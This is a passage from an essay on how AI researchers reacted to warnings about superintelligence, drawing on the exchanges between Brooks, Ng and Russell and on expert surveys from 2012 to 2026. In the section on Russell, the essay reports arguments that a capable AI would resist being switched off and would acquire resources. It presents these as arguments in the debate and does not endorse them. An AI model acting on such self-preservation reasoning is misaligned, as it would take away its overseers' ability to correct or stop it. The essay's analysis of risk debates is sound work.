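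These were serious arguments, and Brooks had built more working robots than almost anyone who disagreed with him. His weakest step was from "nobody knows how to do this" to "centuries", because nobody can get a date from a list of unsolved problems without knowing how fast people will solve them. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that everyone was guessing. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes a comment in which Sotala replied that, in that case, Brooks should not be so sure AI was far away. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

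Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made one of the best-known remarks in the debate. In an interview in early 2015, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it now.

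Ng supported the joke with an argument. Translation programs had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did, so he reasoned that people must learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know how to "productively work on that". A year later, he shortened the comparison at a business conference. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as saying that worrying about killer robots "is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The original was a claim about what researchers could usefully do, but the short version, which people repeated, sounds more like a claim that only silly people worry.

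Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered Ng's Mars comparison a few years later in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He added that people were pouring money into more capable AI but not into moving to Mars. He thought a better comparison was a plan to settle Mars that ignored what the settlers would breathe.

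Russell's asteroid comparison answers the complaint that the danger is far off, but not quite Ng's complaint that there was nothing to do yet. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, but nobody in 2015 knew how a superintelligent machine would work. The AAAI panel, which included Ng, had already offered a partial reply when it recommended research on verifying how complex programs behave.

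### What Russell thought the danger was

Brooks and Ng both wrote as if the worry were that a machine might become conscious and turn malevolent. In a 2014 reply to Brooks and others, Russell said the concern was instead "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a goal that people had specified badly.

His argument comes from the mathematics of optimisation. Suppose a program controls several quantities, but its goal depends on only some of them. The program will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so does not count against the goal and may advance it slightly.

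An invented example shows how this works. A program divides 100 units of water between a farmer's crops, which get *x*, and a river, which keeps *y*, so *x* + *y* = 100. The farmer tells the program to maximise *x*, but also cares about the river and values the result at *x* + 10√*y*. A clumsy program that manages to divert only 75 units to the crops leaves 25 in the river, which the farmer values at 75 + 50 = 125. A perfect program diverts all 100 units and leaves the river dry, which the farmer values at 100. The more capable program leaves the farmer worse off, although it has no malice and does exactly what the farmer asked.

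Russell also argued, as Steve Omohundro had at the first AGI conference, that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, thought machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell thought nobody would need to, because a machine cannot finish its task if someone switches it off.

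Brooks later objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing. The farm program might have an excellent model of the river, but its goal would not make it use that model to save the fish.

A better objection is that the farmer would notice the dry river and change the instructions. People correct badly specified programs all the time, and the psychologist Steven Pinker expected the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with the serious risks. So the real disagreement is over whether people could still correct a system much more capable than they were if it had a reason to avoid correction. Brooks's lizards and Ng's translation programs have little bearing on that question, although they are relevant to when it might matter.

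### OpenAI's launch and Bostrom's talk in Phoenix

In December 2015, while much of the field was in Montreal for NIPS, a group including Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. Altman later recalled that people thought the founders were crazy to say they would work on AGI. He also says that an eminent scientist at a large company's laboratory privately told reporters that the new group was not very good and that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI. If he remembers correctly, the scientist tried to impose the kind of reputational penalty that researchers are said to have faced at conferences for discussing AGI. But Altman did not name the scientist, a rival laboratory had competitive reasons to disparage a newcomer, and OpenAI still hired several admired young researchers.

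*Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a better account of what happened two months later, when Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University who was there, called Bostrom the most controversial speaker "in recent memory". Several people complained on social media that the conference had given Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others urged colleagues to keep an open mind, though Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed that most researchers shrugged and went back to work.

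In a panel discussion after Bostrom's talk, Etzioni got a supportive laugh by pointing out that the talk had been blissfully free of data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said the discussion was as if biologists had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by talking only about how people might abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point that "cuts both ways", since there must also be risks nobody has thought of yet.

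Conitzer then explained his colleagues' reluctance in much the same way as the simplest version of the claim about conferences. He said that early promises had failed, AI had acquired a bad reputation, and researchers had "learned to be careful". Their field had "fought very hard to establish itself as a respected scientific discipline", and they wanted to avoid anything that looked like hype. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the technology industry, had made a related complaint in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, that the "mythology" of artificial beings led to periodic disappointments that damaged careers and start-ups.

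Conitzer's essay is probably the clearest contemporary statement by an insider that past AI winters made researchers avoid talk of superintelligence. He had some sympathy for the other side and had received a grant from the $10 million Musk gave for research on keeping AI beneficial. But he did not test his explanation, and he gave technical reasons too. Programs that beat people at chess had turned out to have little other use, so researchers had learned to assume that the hard problems lay elsewhere. A young researcher who had never heard of an AI winter could have disliked Bostrom's talk for that reason alone.

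### Two polls of experts

Bostrom did have some data on what experts believed. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed them in 2012 and 2013, and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They then asked how soon superintelligence might follow, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity.

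Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid the usual ones. They thought "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would associate the survey with particular groups, and they avoided "human-level" because it "generates resistance". They wanted as many replies as possible and expected the usual terms to put respondents off. In their letter to the most cited authors, they asked for replies "especially" from those who thought the exercise futile.

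The survey went to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI meetings in Oxford, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. The dates in the table are medians, and the last column shows the average probability respondents gave to an outcome that was bad or extremely bad for humanity.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Bad or extremely bad |
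|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI meetings | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The total depends heavily on who replied. AGI enthusiasts made up 42% of the respondents, and Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that they were likely to expect early dates. He counted only the 29 most cited authors as leading experts. His own 2017 survey of conference authors gave later dates.

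Taken alone, though, those 29 were hardly dismissive. Their median date for an even chance was 2050, only ten years later than the AGI group's, and on average they gave an 8% probability to an "existential catastrophe". The AGI group, who were the keenest to build such machines, were also the most worried about them and gave 24%.

The other 71 highly cited authors may have thought differently. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to do so. Three then replied, and the two from the most cited group expected machine intelligence earlier than that group's average, but three replies are too few to show what the others thought.

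In March 2016 Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed a more select group. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are elected for sustained contributions to the field. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, and Walsh names Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum and Brooks among them.

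None of the 80 chose the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

### "More than 25 years"

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

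Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked nobody whether superintelligence was a threat, and had then counted Russell among the people who thought it was not. The same figures would have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Müller and Bostrom's survey did ask about the effects, and more than half of the most cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors replied, but Etzioni had no comparable figure.

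Dafoe and Russell were right that the two polls mostly agree. Someone who held the median views of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll would have seen an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and then an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, that person would have ticked "more than 25 years", and would also have had to accept about a one in four chance of superintelligence by 2080 (½ × ½), within the lifetime of many people alive in 2016. This calculation is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows how little anyone could learn from Etzioni's answer options.

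The third option in Etzioni's poll was also very wide. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to tick the same box as one who expected it in 2700. Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that many fellows would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could. One comment he published put it at "centuries most likely", but the poll doesn't show how many fellows agreed.

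Asking for a best guess about the date is also the wrong way to assess risk. Someone who expects a house to stand for another 60 years may still insure it against burning down this year. The most cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom gave a median of 2024 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, about a decade after they answered. Etzioni's respondents had no way to report a small chance of an early date.

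Concern about superintelligence did not depend on expecting it soon. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the dates in his own survey seemed too early to him. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) likewise predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. It argued that research should begin because a good outcome would probably take several decades of work, as with climate change.

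Whether "more than 25 years" is reassuring depends on how long preparation would take, which neither poll covered. A field that expects such machines in 60 years can reasonably leave the problem alone if making them safe takes five years, but it has about ten years to spare if that takes 50. Etzioni came close to accepting this when he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, which is roughly the scale Bostrom had in mind.

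### Was the field denying its own goal?

In his 2019 article, Russell accused colleagues of putting great effort into "various forms of denial" instead of thinking hard about the risks. He listed arguments he had read or heard at conferences. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that no machine had ever killed millions of people, so none ever would.

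Russell's main example was the first report from Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford, known as AI100, published in 2016. The report said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell said that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared the statement to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, he wrote, and he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against anything that looked like an attack.

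Russell's reading is slightly uncharitable. A "race of superhuman robots" is an image from films, and someone could think it impossible without ruling out a very capable program. But the authors did write that something superhuman was probably not even possible, and in a report meant to calm the public they should have explained why. Horvitz had asked the study to find out whether such outcomes were possible and how they might arise, and the authors dismissed the question in one line.

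Similar views were already common in 2006, when the organisers of a conference for the field's 50th anniversary asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 people who voted chose "never", and another 41% chose more than 50 years. The audience included students and theorists as well as leading researchers. A quarter of the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's survey also chose "never" for superintelligence, and they answered anonymously, so they had no need to reassure the public. Their opinion was apparently sincere, so "denial" seems the wrong word for it, at least in their case.

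Some computer scientists had taken the danger seriously decades earlier. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

### Arguments and insults

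Sceptics pointed to the lack of any known path to superintelligence, and often complained that nobody could say what it was. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, called "intelligence" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that people pack with many meanings. On this view, asking when machines will reach human-level intelligence is a bit like asking when they will reach human-level health. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further, arguing that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions.

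Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow them to. This is a good answer to Kelly but a weaker one to Brooks, who was mainly objecting to forecasts. Something people cannot define can still endanger them, but they will find it very hard to forecast.

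Sceptics also thought that nearer problems deserved the attention. Ng worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and the panel at which Etzioni joked about Bostrom's data was supposed to be about unemployment. Etzioni complained that prophets of doom ignored the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Dafoe and Russell thought this made no more sense than accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of ignoring cheap electricity. But time and money are limited. During the Phoenix conference, speakers at another scientific meeting called for a tenth of AI research budgets to be spent on studying AI's effects on society, and Conitzer doubted that colleagues short of funds would welcome the idea.

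Some of the response was mockery. Etzioni published a comment from one of the fellows that called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces the comment. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for printing it, and Bostrom accepted. Brooks ended his essay by calling the worry "pure fear mongering". The complaints that Bostrom should not have had a platform in Phoenix are more telling than either remark, because they were about whether anyone should hear his argument at all.

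Even so, arguments were clearly more common than ridicule in what researchers published. Brooks spent most of his essay on robots and only a few lines on insults. Ng gave reasons for his joke, and the AAAI panel was polite throughout. Two of the three fellows' comments that BioEdge reproduces are about how hard the problem is. Published writing probably makes the field look more courteous than it was, since people are ruder in person than in print and hardly anyone records that rudeness.

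Researchers more often answered the wrong argument than ridiculed the warnings. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Etzioni objects that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". Ng told an interviewer that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience, and Brooks wrote about machines that would have to be "intentionally evil". Each had good reasons to reject the danger he described, which was close to the version in films and newspapers. But Russell's problem of a capable program with an incomplete goal requires neither sentience nor malice, and none of these replies addressed it.

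## What language researchers believed about AGI, and what they thought others believed

The published replies to Bostrom came mostly from prominent researchers. They don't show what everyone else privately thought about AGI, or what each researcher supposed the others thought. Testing for pluralistic ignorance requires both. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) collected both in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* from people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with programs that read and write human language.

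The NLP Community Metasurvey ran in May and June 2022. Two large language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, had revived discussion of AGI by then, but ChatGPT's release was still about five months away. The survey's organizers worried, among other things, that young researchers might avoid a topic they thought important because they expected colleagues not to value it and reviewers to reject it.

The idea came from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their own profession in 2009. They suspected that the received wisdom in a field often rests on "what most people think most people think".

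### Asking everyone to predict the result

Respondents read a series of statements and marked each one "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option, though they could call a question ill-posed, say they did not know enough, or decline to answer. After each group of statements, they predicted what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree at least weakly, choosing from five equal bands between 0–20% and 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands.

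Suppose ten people predict what percentage of researchers agree with a statement. One chooses 0–20%, three choose 20–40%, four choose 40–60% and two choose 60–80%. Using the midpoint of each range, their average prediction is (10 + 3 × 30 + 4 × 50 + 2 × 70) / 10 = 44%. If 70% of researchers agree, the group has underestimated support by 26 percentage points.

The bands make the method somewhat imprecise. If 58% of researchers agree with a statement and every respondent knows this, they will all choose the 40–60% band, and the average prediction will be 50%. A gap of less than ten points therefore means little, but the bands alone cannot explain a gap of thirty.

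Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 counted as active researchers, meaning they had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's leading society. They made up about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that standard. About 58% of the 327 were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and only 3% were in China, compared with 9% of members. To publicize the survey, Michael and colleagues handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin and wrote to senior authors, but 37% of respondents heard about it through Twitter.

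This skew affects the check on respondents' predictions as well as the reported opinions. Respondents predicted the views of all active NLP researchers, but Michael and colleagues could compare those predictions only with the views of the people who replied. If people interested in AGI were more likely to take part, a prediction that looks accurate may have been too high for the field as a whole.

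### A controversy that researchers knew about

Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the community should use. 58% of respondents agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Among those who thought AGI important, 74% saw significant progress towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not.

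The predictions on both statements split much as the answers did, and Michael and colleagues concluded that AGI was "a known controversy". They advised authors not to take it for granted that AGI was coming soon or that the idea was ill-defined, because much of their audience would disagree with either assumption.

Respondents were much worse at predicting opinions on other subjects.

| Statement, shortened | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
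|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring fields | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |

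The predictions in the table range only from 47% to 65%, while the actual answers range from 17% to 88%. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure may guess near the middle. If so, respondents would have looked well informed about their peers' views on AGI even if they knew nothing, because the true figures were also near the middle. The respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, at 20.9 points.

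So the community may not have known that AGI divided it. But if most of these researchers had taken AGI seriously and, like Katz's fraternity members, thought their colleagues disagreed, the average prediction would have been well below 50%. It was not, which is good evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AGI among them in 2022.

By 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI had been talking openly about AGI for years, and anyone on Twitter could watch researchers argue about it. The 2022 survey is therefore not evidence about 2005. A similar survey then might have found a large gap between what researchers believed and what they thought others believed, or no gap at all.

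Respondents to the survey misjudged their colleagues most on scaling. They thought nearly half believed that more data and computing power would be enough, when only about one in six did. A taboo on AGI would have produced the opposite error. Supporters of scaling were probably more visible than their numbers would suggest, which is one of the causes of pluralistic ignorance that Miller describes. Results since then have supported the minority's view more than the majority's. Language models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But developers have also changed how they train the models, so these results don't isolate the effect of scaling.

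### Large effects without the word "AGI"

Michael and colleagues also found that 73% of respondents agreed that automation from AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. And 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The 36% figure doesn't measure how likely respondents thought such a catastrophe was, because they were asked only whether it was plausible. But some respondents said that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed to something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%), so the worry was not confined to the futurists whom sceptics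 usually had in mind.

Almost a quarter of respondents believed AI might transform society but did not think AGI should be a priority. They may have found the term vague, or thought narrower systems would be enough to bring about that change. Someone who judged the field's interest in AI's long-term effects by its willingness to discuss AGI would have missed these people.

Many respondents also expected another bust. When asked about an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs fall by at least half from their peak, 30% expected one within ten years and 62% within thirty. Majorities expected a winter eventually and called AGI a priority, so many researchers probably held both views. We would not expect this under the simplest version of the claim, that the experience of winters makes people dismiss AGI.

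### What authors at the major conferences expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a longer record of private opinion at the major conferences and covers AI beyond NLP. It appeared in a journal in October 2025. In the summer of 2022, the team surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people (17% of those invited) took part. In October 2023 they added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and a journal, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. They compared both surveys with a similar one from 2016.

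Like Müller and Bostrom, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but they defined it more strictly. Unaided machines had to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked how likely it was that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". Not everyone saw every question, so the last column includes the number of people who answered the safety question.

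| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted AI safety research to get more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | 49% of 167 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 68% of 263 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 70% of 1,329 |

Private opinion was less dismissive than the public mood. In 2016, the year Etzioni got his laugh in Phoenix, the typical author already gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. If these authors were at all like the people in that room, some of those who laughed would have given the same answer on an anonymous form.

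Support for safety research rose mostly between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, while the expected date hardly moved. The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. These researchers seem to have decided that the risks deserved more work before they came to expect the machines sooner, which fits the argument that concern about AI does not have to depend on a short timetable.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three more direct questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. For the broadest wording, which 1,321 people answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much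 higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

All these figures are rough. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047 but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of 524 conference authors, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Researchers who had thought the question through would probably not give answers that depended so heavily on the wording.

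Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people, and 10.3% about the social effects. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that the survey did not mainly attract people with a cause. It is a little odd that people who saw at least a 5% chance of catastrophe from their own field had mostly not thought much about it. A taboo would explain this, but so would researchers spending their time on papers with near deadlines.

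### Private worry and public impatience

Other answers help explain why people who gave these probabilities could still sound dismissive. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can believe this and still see a serious risk if they think other people are worried about the wrong one. Brooks and Ng had argued in a similar way against fears of conscious or malevolent machines.

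Grace and colleagues also summarised Russell's argument that a very capable system gives people what they ask for instead of what they want. A small majority of respondents (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This is close to what Ng had said in 2015, before people shortened his Mars comparison. Someone can defend this view of research strategy without fear of embarrassment.

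Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. If the AI winters had made people dismissive, older researchers should have worried less than younger ones, so the finding doesn't support that explanation. The test is imperfect, because many senior researchers in 2023 had started their careers after the slump of the 1990s.

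The researchers' forecasts were poor on at least one subject, mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars for solving each.

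### AAAI's survey of 2025

AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, published that March. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and just over half were in North America. The result that got the most attention was that more than three quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, as Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash*.

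TechSpot gives the figure as 76% of all 475 researchers, but probably fewer than 475 answered the question. AAAI let people choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. Those who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger opinions about AGI than their colleagues.

The result also doesn't show that respondents dismissed AGI, since someone can expect AGI within ten years and still think it will take a new idea as well as bigger computers. Among AAAI's respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, about 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, in which many AAAI members had worked. They may have been right, but they were also judging the prospects of their own specialities.

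About twenty months after the report, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. This makes it harder to argue that recent methods cannot produce deep reasoning. It doesn't settle whether scaling leads to AGI, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and poor at other things, and people disagree about what counts as a "current approach".

The respondents were also cautious about making AGI the goal. According to a post by Van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The choice is slightly artificial, because most companies pursuing AGI say they want an acceptable balance too.

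AAAI's report is also unusually direct about the taboo. Its chapter on ethics and safety repeats Conitzer's explanation from 2016, that researchers had learned from past AI winters to "avoid speculating about the future", and adds that they left such speculation to philosophers such as Bostrom. According to the chapter, a good number of leading academics have recently "bucked that norm" by signing public statements, such as the 2023 letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

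Here the field's main American society says in its own publication that the norm existed and that AI winters caused it. The chapter is less independent evidence than it looks, because it cites Conitzer's essay and Conitzer sat on the panel. But Brooks, Etzioni and Dietterich also sat on the panel, and one might have expected them to object if they thought the description was unfair.

### Surveys and interviews since 2025

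Company leaders were much more confident than the academics in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Kristian Kersting, a professor at Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made large investments that needed to pay off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge gave a less cynical explanation, that people optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies using them.

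If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the surveys miss part of the field. Academics made up 73% of the NLP respondents and 67% of AAAI's, so a university could look more sceptical each year because its optimists had left. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, with those from universities more sceptical about explosive growth than those from companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

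AAAI's panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2009. The interviewers chose their 25 researchers, so the figure cannot be compared with a poll, but it suggests that the idea had become normal for eminent people to discuss. At the time of the interviews, AI systems could not yet improve themselves without people. By the end of 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research there.

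*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. They put five above 10% even if people took pragmatic precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. An expert worried mainly about unemployment could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without believing in superintelligence.

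The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine learning researchers had met few of the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Researchers may often have dismissed the risks because they hadn't read the arguments. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so the same pattern would appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

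*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts still disagreed widely on a much more concrete question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved the next year, which counts against the lower forecasts, though one event cannot show that 30% was unreasonable.

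*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower pace, while 39% chose a faster one. The questions and samples differ too much to measure the change, but opinion has probably shifted considerably.

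### Believing something and being willing to say it

Survey respondents, who are usually anonymous, may say things they would not tell colleagues under their own names, so their answers may not reveal a taboo. Michael and colleagues came closest to measuring one, but they asked respondents what their colleagues believed, not how those colleagues would treat someone who raised AGI.

A researcher can know that most colleagues take AGI seriously and still have good reason to keep quiet. If a paper on AGI goes to three reviewers picked at random from a field in which 58% consider the subject a priority, the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%. Many such reviewers would still judge the paper fairly. But if one hostile review can get a borderline paper rejected, an even split in the field may keep an ambitious student almost as quiet as a hostile majority would.

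Michael and colleagues also warn that some respondents were probably signalling which camp they belonged to, or reacting against what they saw as received wisdom, so the answers may not purely reflect private beliefs. Someone tired of hearing about AGI on Twitter might disagree with a statement about it more firmly in a survey than in conversation.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard that used nearly the same extinction question as Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the conference authors. People who attend an evening event about existential risk are not typical, and the difference shows how far self-selection can move a result. Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection by paying participants and saying little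 about the subject in their invitations.

Some testimony suggests that people at AI companies still say less in public than they believe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that Chivers (2026) covered in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and it concerns what people tell journalists rather than conference reviewers. An anonymous survey alone would not reveal such a gap, because someone may answer the form honestly and give a milder answer on stage.

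Researchers could measure the penalty for mentioning AGI more directly by sending reviewers the same paper with one of two introductions, only one of which presents the work as a step towards AGI, and comparing the scores. They could also ask authors whether they had ever cut a sentence linking their work to AGI before submitting a paper. Because these studies would come about twenty years later, even a clear result wouldn't settle how reviewers treated AGI in 2005.

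## Which risks the conferences studied, 2016 to 2026

In June 2016, four months after Bostrom spoke in Phoenix, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately. The paper was about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) noted that public discussion had dwelt on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal. They thought progress did not require such cases, and that raising them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

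If a norm against AGI talk affected which risks people studied, this paper is a good place to look for its influence. It was clearly written with knowledge of the worries about superintelligence, and it deliberately presents them as something else.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

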